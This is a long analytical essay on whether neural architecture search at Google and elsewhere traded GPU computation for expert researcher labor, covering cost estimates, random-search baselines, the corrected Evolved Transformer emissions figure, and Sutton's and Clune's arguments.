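The rental cost of a search is its GPU-days times 24 times the hourly price. At $0.50 an hour, for example, the first search costs 22,400 × 24 × $0.50 = $268,800. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, used two cloud prices for a P100. It cost $0.43 an hour if the provider could interrupt the job at any time and $1.46 otherwise, or about $10 and $35 per GPU-day. These 2019 P100 prices probably overstate what an hour on the older K40 was worth. Google also owned its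 processors and presumably paid less than a customer would.

The best available range for a researcher's pay is The New York Times's $300,000 to $500,000 a year for AI specialists. In the last column of this table, the low case combines the lower processor price with the higher researcher pay, and the high case does the reverse.

| Search | GPU-days | Child networks | Rental cost | Researcher time at the same price |
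|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 12,800 | $231,000 to $785,000 | 5.5 months to 2.6 years |
| NASNet | 2,000 | 20,000 | $21,000 to $70,000 | 2 to 12 weeks |
| AmoebaNet | 3,150 | 20,000 | $33,000 to $110,000 | 3 to 19 weeks |

The last column gives the labor that each search had to save to pay for itself, not the labor it actually saved. That amount depends on the salaries of the people being replaced. At $110,000 a year, the median pay in Kaggle's survey of American data scientists, the first search costs as much as two to seven years of work. A company paying typical salaries would therefore have found the trade much less attractive than Google did.

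These costs cover one run of each search, which is enough to repeat a known method, but the researchers needed more runs to find out whether their methods worked. To compare evolution with a controller and with random sampling, Real and colleagues ran each method five times at full scale. Fifteen runs at 3,150 GPU-days each make 47,250 GPU-days, or $490,000 to $1.7 million, not counting earlier tuning runs. Zoph and colleagues built three networks from what they call their best three searches, so they ran at least three. Zoph and Le report three sets of image experiments with different search spaces, and only the last gave their headline result.

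### The missing labor figures

In *Systems and Machine Learning*, a slide deck from early 2018, Dean came closest to describing the researcher effort that was replaced. On a chart of accuracy against computational cost, he labeled the hand-designed networks "Years of effort by top ML researchers in the world," but he did not say how many years or researchers. Real (2018), in a blog post about AmoebaNet titled *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*, likewise wrote of careful design by experts over years of difficult research.

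In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google (2021) wanted to know whether a 2018 search had used less computation to find an efficient network than earlier development work had. They concluded that nobody could make the comparison, because researchers rarely if ever report all the computation used to develop a model. Computers can log that automatically, but working hours are harder to reconstruct, especially when the same people work on several projects at once.

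Since the researcher time saved is unknown, consider two guesses. If each search saved four researcher-years, the first search used 22,400 / 4 = 5,600 GPU-days per researcher-year saved, and NASNet's used 500. If each saved only half a researcher-year, the rates become 44,800 and 4,000. These rates ignore any computation the human designers used. At the prices above, the cost of a researcher-year buys between about 8,600 and 48,400 GPU-days, so NASNet's search saved money under either guess. The first search saved money if it replaced four years of work, but if it replaced half a year, it did so only with the cheapest processors and the best-paid researchers.

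The searches did not replace all of the "years of effort" by a whole field that Dean described, so the four years should not be compared with that total. The field's effort produced much more than the last hand-designed network on his chart, including the types of layer that Google's search programs then arranged. The fair comparison is with the time a good team would have needed in 2017 to improve on the existing designs, starting from everything already known. Half a year to a few years seems a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess.

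The marginal rate is even harder to estimate. Real and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of networks trained. Evolution gained accuracy faster early on, but by the end it and the controller seemed to be approaching the same ceiling. Near that ceiling, another day on 450 GPUs added very little accuracy. Measuring the effect of labor would require repeating a search after more or fewer researcher-days of work and comparing the computation needed to reach the same accuracy. None of Google's early papers reports such an experiment.

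### What the computation bought

Comparing GPU-days with researcher effort assumes that both produced equally good results. This was nearly true of the first search. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, Zoph and Le's best network made 19 more errors than the best human design in their comparison, a version of DenseNet. It was also larger, with 37.4 million weights to the DenseNet's 25.6 million. Zoph and Le objected that this was "not an exact comparison," because the DenseNet used 1 × 1 convolutions to reduce its size and their search space did not offer them. That fairly explains why the human design did better, but deciding to use such layers is part of a designer's work.

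The human design was further ahead at smaller sizes. A searched network with 7.1 million weights had an error rate of 4.47 percent, compared with 4.10 percent for a DenseNet with 7.0 million. Google's search used 22,400 GPU-days and produced a network slightly worse than the best human design. It also produced evidence that the method worked, which was probably more valuable to the company than the network.

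NASNet did better, and in 2017 it roughly matched Shake-Shake, a network designed by people, on CIFAR-10. The largest NASNet had a slightly lower error rate than Shake-Shake with cutout (2.40 percent against 2.56) and a slightly higher one without it (2.97 percent against 2.86). Cutout is a training trick that blanks out a random square of each picture so that the network cannot rely on any single detail.

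On ImageNet, NASNet classified 82.7 percent of pictures correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. The paper's comparison also lists an unpublished human design with the same accuracy, SENet, by Hu, Shen and Sun. SENet adds small side branches that learn how much weight to give each of a layer's filters. Zoph and colleagues acknowledge the tie in their results, though in the conclusion they write that their models beat all human-designed ones "in all cases." NASNet did reach this accuracy with 44 percent less arithmetic, using 23.8 billion multiplications and additions per picture where SENet used 42.3 billion.

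NASNet's clearest gain was in small networks for phones. With about the same computation per image, a small NASNet reached 74.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.6 percent for MobileNet and 70.9 percent for ShuffleNet, both hand-designed for phones. A system for locating objects in images also beat the previous best by 4 percentage points when it used NASNet's features. Human designers had presumably put less effort into these problems than into the ImageNet record, so a search that takes the same computation on any problem has the most room to improve on their work there.

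AmoebaNet's 83.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet calls for more caution. Real and colleagues describe it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand designs, but the version that reached this figure has 469 million weights and uses 104 billion operations per picture, about two and a half times as many operations as SENet. The largest human design in their comparison uses 34.7 billion. SENet is missing from the comparison because its designers had tested it on a different version of ImageNet. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so without a human design of similar size one can't tell how much of the record came from the architecture. At about NASNet's size, AmoebaNet reached 82.8 percent, practically the same as NASNet and SENet.

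By early 2018, searches roughly matched the best human designers on the standard benchmarks, and their networks often needed fewer operations. The quality was close enough to equal to make the exchange rates above meaningful. Human designers were also still improving their networks, and produced SENet at about the same time as NASNet without a search of this kind.

### Hand design uses computation too

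The calculations so far ignored C₁, the computation that human designers use. Strubell and her co-authors made one of the few records of it, using the logs of a project that some of them had worked on. The project developed LISA, a network that analyzes the grammar of sentences and labels who did what to whom. The paper on LISA won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2018.

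Over the 172 days it took to develop LISA, the researchers launched 4,789 training jobs, most of them in 123 small grid searches over settings. The jobs used 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to running about 60 GPUs continuously throughout. Strubell and colleagues estimated that renting this computation in the cloud would cost $103,000 to $350,000. At the pay reported by The New York Times, one researcher would have cost $141,000 to $236,000 over the same period, but the team worked at least partly at a university, where people earn far less. Computation was probably one of the project's largest costs, even though people led the work from start to finish.

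LISA's total was also five times as much computation as the NASNet search used and nearly half as much as Zoph and Le's. The comparison is rough because LISA processes language, not images, and its total includes every failed idea, while NASNet's covers a single search and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. LISA may also have used more computation than most projects, since the conference authors surveyed by Bouthillier and Varoquaux typically trained fewer than 50 models during tuning.

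Even so, LISA changes the interpretation of the formula for the average rate. If hand design of a comparable network takes 10,000 GPU-days and a search takes 2,000, then C₂ − C₁ is negative. The search saves both labor and computation, so a rate of exchange between them does not apply. If hand design takes 100 GPU-days, nearly all of the search's computation goes toward replacing labor. The early papers do not report which case applied to DenseNet, SENet or the other networks that the searches competed with. The missing figure for computation used in hand design therefore matters as much as the missing figure for researcher hours, and it would have been much easier to record.

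On his slides, Dean put three question marks after his proposal for a hundredfold increase in computation. Elsewhere in the same deck, he wrote that techniques like AutoML can multiply the computation wanted for training by 5 to 1,000. Even 1,000 may seem too low, since one search trains 20,000 child networks.

The factor makes sense relative to a single full training run, because the child networks are small and the search trains them only briefly. For the AmoebaNet result on CIFAR-10, Real and his colleagues trained the final network for 600 passes over the data, compared with 25 for each child network. The final network also had about 1.8 times as many cells and a third more filters per layer. The arithmetic in a convolution grows roughly with the square of the number of filters, so training the final network once took about as much computation as training 24 × 1.8 × 1.8, or nearly 80,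 child networks. The search trained 20,000 child networks, so it used about 250 times as much computation as that final training run.

Measured figures from a later search give a similar result. In December 2018, Google's researchers searched for a better version of the Transformer, the language architecture, and found the Evolved Transformer. According to Patterson and colleagues, the search took 2.91 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and training the resulting network took 1.03 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of about 280. Dean's factor of 100 is therefore the right order of magnitude, though a little low, if we compare searching for a network with training one.

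But an expert trains many networks before settling on one. A single LISA model took 120 GPU-hours to train, while the whole project took 239,942, or about 2,000 times as many. A search that used 250 times the computation of the final training run would have needed less than a project like LISA, but about five or six times as much as a researcher who stops after 40 or 50 full-sized trials. Neither comparison shows a hundredfold increase over the computation experts used.

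### An estimate corrected by a factor of 88

The best-known estimate of what an architecture search costs turned out to be wrong. It came from Strubell and her colleagues, who based it on the paper describing the Evolved Transformer. They estimated that running that search on GPUs would have cost $943,000 to $3.2 million in rent and emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times as much as an average car over its lifetime, fuel included. In return, they noted, the best score for translating English into German rose by 0.1, from 29.6 to 29.7, on BLEU, a scale that measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

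The estimate went wrong by treating all 979 million training steps of the search as steps on a large Transformer. A large Transformer trains for 300,000 steps, which takes 84 hours on eight P100s. Dividing 979 million by 300,000 and multiplying by 84 gives about 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, or more than 91,000 GPU-days, four times as many as Zoph and Le's search used. But Google's researchers had searched with a small proxy task, as the NASNet team had, and enlarged only the best designs.

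Patterson and colleagues examined the actual run, which had used 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days, or 1,360 chip-days. They found that the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organization. For Google, with its own chips and more efficient data centers, the emissions estimate was 88 times too high. Strubell and her co-authors had also estimated the TPU time from a smaller model and got 32,623 hours. The real search took 32,640 chip-hours, so the error came from the conversion to GPUs.

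The correction came from an interested party, since its authors included Dean, Le, David So and Chen Liang, and the last three had run the search. But only Google could have known which processors ran and for how long, and Strubell herself suggested improvements to the paper. The episode is mainly a warning about such reconstructions. Careful researchers working from a published paper misjudged the cost of a search by more than an order of magnitude, even on the computation side, where records exist.

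Patterson and colleagues also objected that newspapers had reported the figure as what it takes to train one model. They argued that, in practice, researchers run a search once for each combination of problem domain and search space, and then anyone can train the resulting model. They compared the search to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient light bulb, where nobody would count the simulation again for every bulb sold.

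Their example was Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion weights that used the Evolved Transformer. They calculated that the more efficient architecture avoided 48.5 metric tons of emissions in Meena's training, about 15 times the 3.2 tons that the search had emitted. The calculation assumes that Google would otherwise have trained Meena on an ordinary Transformer, and that no engineer would have found a similar reduction by hand. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that a later search found Primer, a network that matched the original Transformer's quality and ran 4.2 times faster, compared with about 1.3 times for the Evolved Transformer.

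These are good reasons to run a search, but they have little to do with Dean's trade of computation for expert labor. In the Meena example, Google used some computation on a search and saved more in training. That saving would be the same even if the search had required a dozen experts.

### When researchers replaced computation

Efficient Neural Architecture Search, or ENAS (Pham, Guan, Zoph, Le and Dean, early 2018), cut the computation needed for architecture search to about a thousandth of the original amount. Earlier searches threw away a child network's weights after measuring its accuracy. ENAS instead trains one large network that contains all the candidates as different paths through it. When the controller proposes a new child, the system reuses the weights along that path and doesn't have to train them from scratch.

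Differentiable Architecture Search (DARTS), which Liu, Simonyan and Yang introduced the same year, does without separate trials. Where an architecture could use, say, a 3 × 3 or a 5 × 5 convolution, the DARTS network uses a weighted mixture of both. Ordinary training adjusts the mixture along with the other weights, and at the end the program keeps the operation with the largest share. A search took 4 GPU-days and found networks about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as NASNet and AmoebaNet. NASNet's search took 500 times as many GPU-days, and Zoph and Le's took 5,600 times as many. At the same cloud prices, a DARTS search costs $41 to $140.

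Processors did not become a thousand times faster between 2016 and 2018. Nearly all of the saving came from researchers' ideas, so here skilled labor replaced computation. The change from Zoph and Le's search to NASNet's had been a smaller case of the same thing, since people had redesigned the search space and the training schedule. (Their new space was good enough that even random sampling in it came close to the controller.)

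The price of this reverse trade can be roughly estimated. Suppose ENAS took five researchers half a year each, which is a guess. At $300,000 to $500,000 a year, their work cost between $750,000 and $1.25 million. Each search with ENAS then saved nearly all of the $21,000 to $70,000 in GPU rental that a NASNet-style search required, so the work would have paid for itself after 11 to 61 searches. Renting the GPUs would have been cheaper for a laboratory that planned a single search, but paying the researchers was a much better investment for a field in which many groups wanted to run searches.

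The compute needed for a search has changed too much for there to be a fixed exchange rate between GPU-days and researcher effort. If we guess that each search saved half a researcher-year, the rate was 44,800 GPU-days per researcher-year for Zoph and Le's search and 8 for DARTS. The rate fell because people had learned more about how to search, which itself took researcher effort.

The lower price matters most for Pichai's version of the argument, in which each developer needs her own search and so cannot share its cost with others. A hundred thousand searches at NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days each would take 200 million GPU-days, or about 550,000 GPUs running for a year, and would cost $2.1 billion to $7 billion in GPU rental. With DARTS, the same number of searches would cost $4 million to $14 million, enough to pay between 8 and 47 researchers for a year.

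## Where the human labor went

Google's argument assumes that the time people spend on the search itself (L₂ in the formula for the average exchange rate) is small. If the people who used to design networks now spend almost as long preparing searches, computation has replaced little of their labor. The early papers don't give the hours, but they describe the decisions people made around each search, and other researchers have measured how much of the accuracy depended on those decisions.

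### What people supplied to NASNet

Zoph and colleagues described their search for NASNet in enough detail to separate the controller's choices from their own. The controller designed a normal cell, whose output has the same height and width as its input, and a reduction cell, which halves both. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picked two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. That makes 5 choices per block and 50 across both cells. With 13 operations to choose from, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to specify one cell and 5 × 10³⁶ ways to specify the pair, although many of these describe the same network.

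People decided the rest. They fixed the order of the cells in the stack, fed each cell the outputs of the two before it, and doubled the number of filters whenever the height and width halved. They described the overall architectures as "manually predetermined." They took the idea of a repeated module from hand-designed networks such as Inception and ResNet, and chose the 13 operations because they were common in the literature. Designers had spent years testing these parts before the search began.

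The researchers also ran small preliminary experiments to choose the search space. For example, they found that networks did better when every separable convolution (one that needs less computation because it filters each input channel separately before mixing them) was applied twice in a row, so they built this repetition into the search space. The two networks related to NASNet came from slightly different search spaces, so the researchers were still making adjustments between searches.

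The NASNet researchers invented a training technique called ScheduledDropPath. It builds on an older technique, DropPath, which switches off random paths through a cell during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. DropPath barely helped NASNet when the probability of switching off a path stayed fixed. ScheduledDropPath raises that probability steadily over the course of training, and it significantly improved final accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the researchers don't say by how much. The controller had no part in this, so some of the accuracy in NASNet's headline results came from work that people did by hand.

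Some of this work has to happen only once, and some comes back with each new problem:

| What people supplied | When someone has to do the work again |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of cell in a fixed stack | For a different kind of data, such as text, but not for more pictures |
| The list of 13 operations | For a different kind of data |
| The number of cells and filters | For every new problem |
| The training recipe | Partly for every new problem |
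| ScheduledDropPath | Probably never, for similar networks |
| Search code and controller settings | Whenever a group has no access to the code |

Most of the work on the list needs doing only once for anyone who stays with pictures, which favors Google's argument. The recurring tasks look modest too. Zoph and colleagues treated the number of cells and filters as settings to adapt to each task, and their ImageNet training recipe was almost identical to one that earlier researchers had used for Inception. They ran a simple search over learning-rate schedules for locating objects in pictures. An expert could do all this fairly quickly, but a developer without one would still have had to choose a network size and a training recipe, the sort of decision Pichai wanted to spare her.

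Only teams inside Google could reuse the search code once it was written. In early 2019, Li and Talwalkar noted in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that the teams behind the first large searches had published their final architectures but not their search code. Any other group that wanted to repeat the work had to write its own.

### How much the search itself added

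One way to test how much the search algorithm contributes is to replace it with random sampling from the same search space. If the random architectures do nearly as well, most of the quality comes from the search space and the training recipe, which people designed.

Zoph and colleagues call random search "slightly worse" than the controller when they explain their method. In their experiment with equal computation, the controller's best network was more than one percentage point ahead after 20 passes over the data, a useful gain for networks that were about 90% accurate. But they also observed that the gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's earlier work. They thought this was partly because they had designed the new search space well, which left the controller less to add.

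Li and Talwalkar, then at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a more careful test in the search space of DARTS, the 2018 method that needs little computation. They complained that earlier researchers had tried very few random architectures. The ENAS team had compared its method with only one, and the DARTS team had tried 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search, each with about as much computation as DARTS. One starts training many random architectures and keeps only the top quarter at each stage, which let it try more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The other trains one set of shared weights, as ENAS does, and uses it to score thousands of random architectures.

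| Method | CIFAR-10 error (percent) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 | 55.5 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, and its error on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92 percent over six runs. DARTS probably still does slightly better on images. In either case, a program that picks architectures at random and tests them efficiently could achieve most of what the specialized algorithm did.

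Random search also needed some human labor. With DARTS's default settings, random search with shared weights averaged 3.45 percent error over four trials on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar then adjusted the length of training, the size of the network and other settings by hand until the average fell to 3.03 percent. They also found that the ENAS and DARTS teams had not documented how they tuned their final networks.

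These experiments test the search algorithm, but random search still tries many networks and keeps the best, so they don't show how much searching of any kind adds. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed the selection too. They took eight search methods and five collections of pictures. For each pairing, they trained eight architectures drawn blindly from the method's search space, ran the search eight times, and trained the winners with the same recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement:

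RI = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the improvements over random networks ranged from −0.48 to 0.74 percent. In 13 of the 40 pairings, the searched networks did worse on average than the random ones, and only one method beat the random networks on all five datasets. DARTS gained 0.32 percent on CIFAR-10. If its random networks averaged 97 percent, as such networks did in a later experiment by the same researchers, the search removed about a tenth of the remaining errors, a real but small benefit for a procedure meant to replace the designer.

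Yang and colleagues then held the search space fixed and varied the training. They trained eight random DARTS architectures with ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to a combination of every popular trick. The fullest recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points over the plainest, whereas the best gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, one of the random networks reached 98.15 percent, only a quarter of a point below the best published result.

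They concluded that many recent records owed more to expert knowledge about training than to search. That is mostly persuasive, but human skill does not account for all of the 3-point gain. The fullest recipe trained for 1,500 passes instead of 600 and used larger networks, both of which required more computation. It also included AutoAugment, a set of image distortions that researchers had found by automatic search. The experiment shows that the architecture mattered less than the training, but it does not establish how much of the training gain came from human labor.

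Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The worst reached 96.18 percent accuracy, the best 97.56 and the average 97.03, so a network picked at random would typically be about half a point below the best. They then replaced the space's operations with a deliberately poor set, including 11 × 11 convolutions, and trained 56 more networks. Accuracy changed by only 0.18 points. They infer that the cell structure, which people designed, accounts for most of the accuracy and that the choice of operations matters little. If this also holds for NASNet's space, which has a similar layout, then the most valuable part of that space was the cell structure its designers fixed before the controller made any choices.

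The eight methods in this benchmark all needed less than 4 GPU-days on CIFAR-10, and most were variants of DARTS. Larger searches may add more, as Zoph and colleagues' lead of over a point suggests, but they measured that lead after short training, when differences between networks tend to be larger.

### Searches that started with less

Some Google researchers saw the human contribution as a problem and tried to remove it. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) wrote that their goal was to "minimize human participation." Every run began with 1,000 copies of a very poor network with a single layer and no convolutions. The program then evolved them by copying the better networks with small random changes, much as AmoebaNet's search later did. Each copy inherited its parent's weights where they still fit.

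Real and colleagues still supplied the list of 11 possible changes, such as inserting a convolution, altering the learning rate or adding a connection that skips layers. They chose these because they resemble what a human designer might do to improve a network. They also wrote the training code and picked the population size. But they set no upper limit on depth or width, and the process produced a fully trained network that needed no further tuning. Zoph and Le, by contrast, had enlarged their best network by hand afterwards.

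The best evolved network reached 94.6 percent on CIFAR-10, against 96.7 for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. Five runs together took 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a seventh of what the Evolved Transformer search later used. The search space also contained a wide version of ResNet, a hand-designed network that scores 96.0 percent, but none of the runs found it. When the researchers switched off selection, so that networks were kept or discarded at random, accuracy stopped at 87.3 percent. The search therefore contributed much more to the result in this space than it does in DARTS's.

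The experiment also included an unusually clean test of how much human labor each new problem requires. Real and colleagues ran the whole procedure once, unchanged, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. It reached 77.0 percent accuracy, well behind the best human design at 82.8 percent but ahead of the original ResNet at 72.8 percent. The second problem took 2 × 10²⁰ operations and practically no design labor.

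Esteban Real's next project, AmoebaNet, accepted more human help by starting from NASNet's search space. A small version had an error of 2.55 percent on CIFAR-10, less than half the 5.4 percent of the 2017 network. The newer network also had a better training recipe, so the search space doesn't explain the whole improvement, but accepting more human help was evidently a quick way to get better results.

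Two years later, the same lead author returned to the original aim in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020). The paper described automated machine learning as "spending machine compute time instead of human research time," but argued that the field was partly failing at it. It said that search spaces need careful composition, which creates "a new burden on researchers" and undermines the purpose of saving their time. Quoc Le, who had helped start the field, was a co-author.

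Each candidate in the search was a short computer program with three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. All three began empty. The search could fill them with 65 basic operations, which the researchers limited to things people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list contained no layers or derivatives, so the search had to find a learning method as well as a network.

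Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Real and colleagues generated programs at random for a very easy task, fitting a straight-line relationship. Even when they allowed only the necessary operations and the correct length, about one in 10 million programs did better than the standard method. In the DARTS space, all 214 random networks scored above 96 percent on a much harder task. The contrast gives a rough idea of how much human knowledge an ordinary search space contains.

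Evolution made progress where random search could not. In one experiment, which allowed only the operations a simple network needs, it produced a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust the weights. The researchers then allowed the full list of operations and used evolution to search for programs that could tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. The best program was right 84.06 percent of the time, compared with 82.22 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total computation. It used several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input and averaging weights during training.

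A two-layer network is a very weak baseline. The winning program could not have contained convolutions, because the search space could not express them. Each of these experiments ran 10,000 processes, one per processor core, typically for 5 days, or 50,000 core-days. At the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, that is enough time to score 9 to 43 trillion programs, compared with NASNet's 20,000 networks.

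Human labor was also needed after the search. The researchers had avoided designing a search space, but they now had to interpret evolved programs that were hard to read, working out what a program's variables meant before they could tune it for a new task. Sometimes a formula happened to produce a good learning rate on the original tasks but would have failed elsewhere, so they looked for such lines and replaced them by hand. They describe this analysis as time-consuming and say later work might automate it. To find out which parts of a program mattered, they removed pieces and inserted them into simpler programs, much as biologists study genes.

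### Using the computation to inform designers

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) objected that architecture search yields one network tuned to one setting and teaches designers little that they can use elsewhere. They instead kept people in charge of the design and used computation to learn which kinds of network tend to work.

They started with a space of about 10¹⁸ networks, each described by 16 numbers, such as the width and depth of each of its four stages. From this space they drew 500 networks at random, trained each for only 10 passes over ImageNet, and plotted what share of them had an error below any given value:

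F(e) = (number of networks with error below e) / n

Comparing two such curves shows whether one family of networks is generally better than another, and is more reliable than comparing the best network from each. The researchers then looked for a pattern, imposed it as a rule, and drew a new sample to see whether the curve got worse.

Using the same value for certain settings in all four stages made no difference, so the researchers stopped varying them by stage. Good networks tended to get wider from stage to stage, and requiring this substantially improved the error distribution of sampled networks. A plot of the 20 best networks showed that their widths grew roughly along a straight line. The final family, RegNet, contains about 3 × 10⁸ networks, each specified by only 6 numbers. A random sample of about 32 is likely to include a good one.

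This took fairly little computation. According to Radosavovic and colleagues, training 100 of the small networks takes about as much arithmetic as fully training one ResNet-50. A sample of 500 therefore takes about as much as 5 full ResNet-50 trainings, and sampling all six versions of the space once would take about as much as 30, excluding the side experiments.

Among phone-sized networks, the best RegNet had an error of 24.5 percent on ImageNet, compared with 26.0 for NASNet, 26.7 for DARTS and 24.3 for AmoebaNet. RegNet was trained with a plain recipe, while most of the others were trained for longer and with various tricks.

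The team also compared RegNet with EfficientNet, a leading family of networks that Google had designed using architecture search and then enlarged by a scaling rule. For a fair comparison, they retrained EfficientNet with their own plain recipe. The error of one large version rose from the published 16.7 percent to 21.5 percent, so 4.8 points of its accuracy had depended on how it was trained. A RegNet that used somewhat less arithmetic per picture had an error of 20.1 percent. EfficientNet stayed ahead among the smallest networks, and it may benefit more from long training than RegNet does. Even so, the result, which comes from a much larger collection of pictures, supports Yang and colleagues' finding.

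Some of the patterns contradicted common practice. The best networks had about 20 blocks whether small or large, although designers usually made larger networks deeper. A person can apply such a rule to the next network without running any experiments. Here computation made designers more productive but did not replace them, since someone still had to look at the plots, guess at a rule and decide what to test next.

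### When a search space repays the work

A defender of Google's argument can accept nearly all of this evidence. People did put their knowledge into the search space and the training recipe, but they did it once, and everyone who later uses the space benefits. On this view, moving labor from individual networks to a search space applies a few experts' skill to many problems.

Whether the investment saves labor depends on three quantities. Let F be the labor to build the search space and its code, v the labor that each search still needs, and m the labor to design one network by hand. For n problems, searching takes less labor than hand design if

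F + n·v < n·m, or n > F / (m − v).

Suppose a search space takes 24 researcher-months to build and designing a network by hand takes 6. If each search still needs 2 months of work, the space has saved as much labor as it took to build after 6 problems. If each search needs 5 months, it takes 24 problems to reach that point, and if each needs 6 or more, it never does. The labor that remains per problem can therefore matter as much as the labor of building the space.

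NASNet is good evidence that n can be large, since its cells carried over from CIFAR-10 to other image tasks with little change beyond the size of the network and the training recipe. RegNet's rules also held up when its designers tried larger networks, longer training and different building blocks. But all of these tasks involve images. Zoph and Le needed a different search space for text, and Google Cloud still tells most users of its search service to define their own search spaces.

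Neural architecture search may still need human labor for each new problem. Yang and colleagues tested eight search methods on four image datasets besides CIFAR-10, using the settings that each method's inventors had tuned on CIFAR-10. Two methods that had beaten random sampling on CIFAR-10 did worse than random sampling on all four. Someone would presumably have had to retune them for each new problem, and none of the eight teams had reported how long the original tuning took. The method in the 2017 evolution experiment did carry over without changes, but its networks fell well short of the best human designs.

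Only problems that need their own architecture count toward n, so companies that can fine-tune a shared network don't add to it. The investment is most likely to be worthwhile for an organization that needs many related networks, such as a phone software company that supports dozens of chips.

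## Is architecture search an instance of the bitter lesson?

Architecture search could be worth doing even if it saved no labor, as long as it eventually produced better networks than people can. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), although the essay does not mention architecture search. Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Zoph and Le used this method to train the controller in their first search.

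### Sutton's argument

Sutton claims that 70 years of AI research have favored "general methods that leverage computation" by a large margin. His first example is chess, where a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching deeply through possible moves on special hardware. The result dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. Researchers first tried to use knowledge of the game to reduce the search their programs needed. They later succeeded by searching on a large scale and letting programs learn to judge positions by playing against themselves.

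In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. Sutton writes that modern vision networks no longer use hand-designed features and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances."

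Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, partly because the knowledge tends to complicate a method and make extra computation harder to use. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

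Cheaper computation lets a general method overtake a hand-designed one only if the hand-designed method levels off, gaining less from each further increase in computation. Otherwise, a hand-designed method that needs a quarter of the computation for the same result keeps its fourfold advantage as computation gets cheaper. Testing the lesson therefore requires measuring how the gap between two methods changes as computation grows, which a comparison at one size can't show.

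Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He wants agents that "can discover like we can," so he advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries and to build in only "meta-methods" that can find such ideas themselves.

### How it differs from Google's argument

Dean based his argument on the cost and supply of experts at the time, whereas Sutton is concerned with which methods work best as computation grows, whatever experts cost.

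Dean and Sutton favor computation over expert design for different reasons. Dean would have no reason to replace skilled designers if they became plentiful and free. Sutton's argument would still hold, because he thinks their knowledge holds better methods back. But if processors stopped getting cheaper, Sutton would lose what he calls the "ultimate reason" for the whole pattern, while Dean could still recommend a search wherever it cost less than an expert.

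Sutton doesn't promise to save labor either. He calls the hand-built speech and game systems a colossal waste of researchers' time, but he wants those researchers to work on general methods instead. A cheap search that gives a small company a mediocre network would support Dean's argument but not Sutton's. A search whose networks kept improving as it used more computation would support Sutton's argument, but it wouldn't support Dean's if it took a dozen experts to run. The performance claim that Google's researchers made in 2017 is therefore much closer to Sutton's thesis than their access claim.

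### Clune's case for searching

Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued that architecture search continues the historical pattern. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, would itself learn how to produce AI at least roughly as smart as people. Clune divided the history of machine learning into three stages. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they write some components and let a learning algorithm work out how best to use them. Once they have enough data and computation, they let the machine learn everything, and the resulting system often performs better.

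Computer vision reached the third stage around 2012, and Clune expected network design to follow. He cited Sutton in support and pointed out that searched architectures held the records on CIFAR and ImageNet, which human scientists had already worked on intensively. He answered the objection that architecture search takes a lot of computation by noting that training deep networks did too in 2010. Architecture search is one of three parts of his program, alongside learning the learning algorithms and generating the training environments. He listed convolution, which Sutton had allowed modern networks to keep, among the things a search might discover.

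Clune also argued from biology that architecture search can work, since evolution, a very simple procedure, produced brains made of many different modules wired together in particular ways. But evolution used what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation." He expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term and said he was highly uncertain which approach would reach general AI first.

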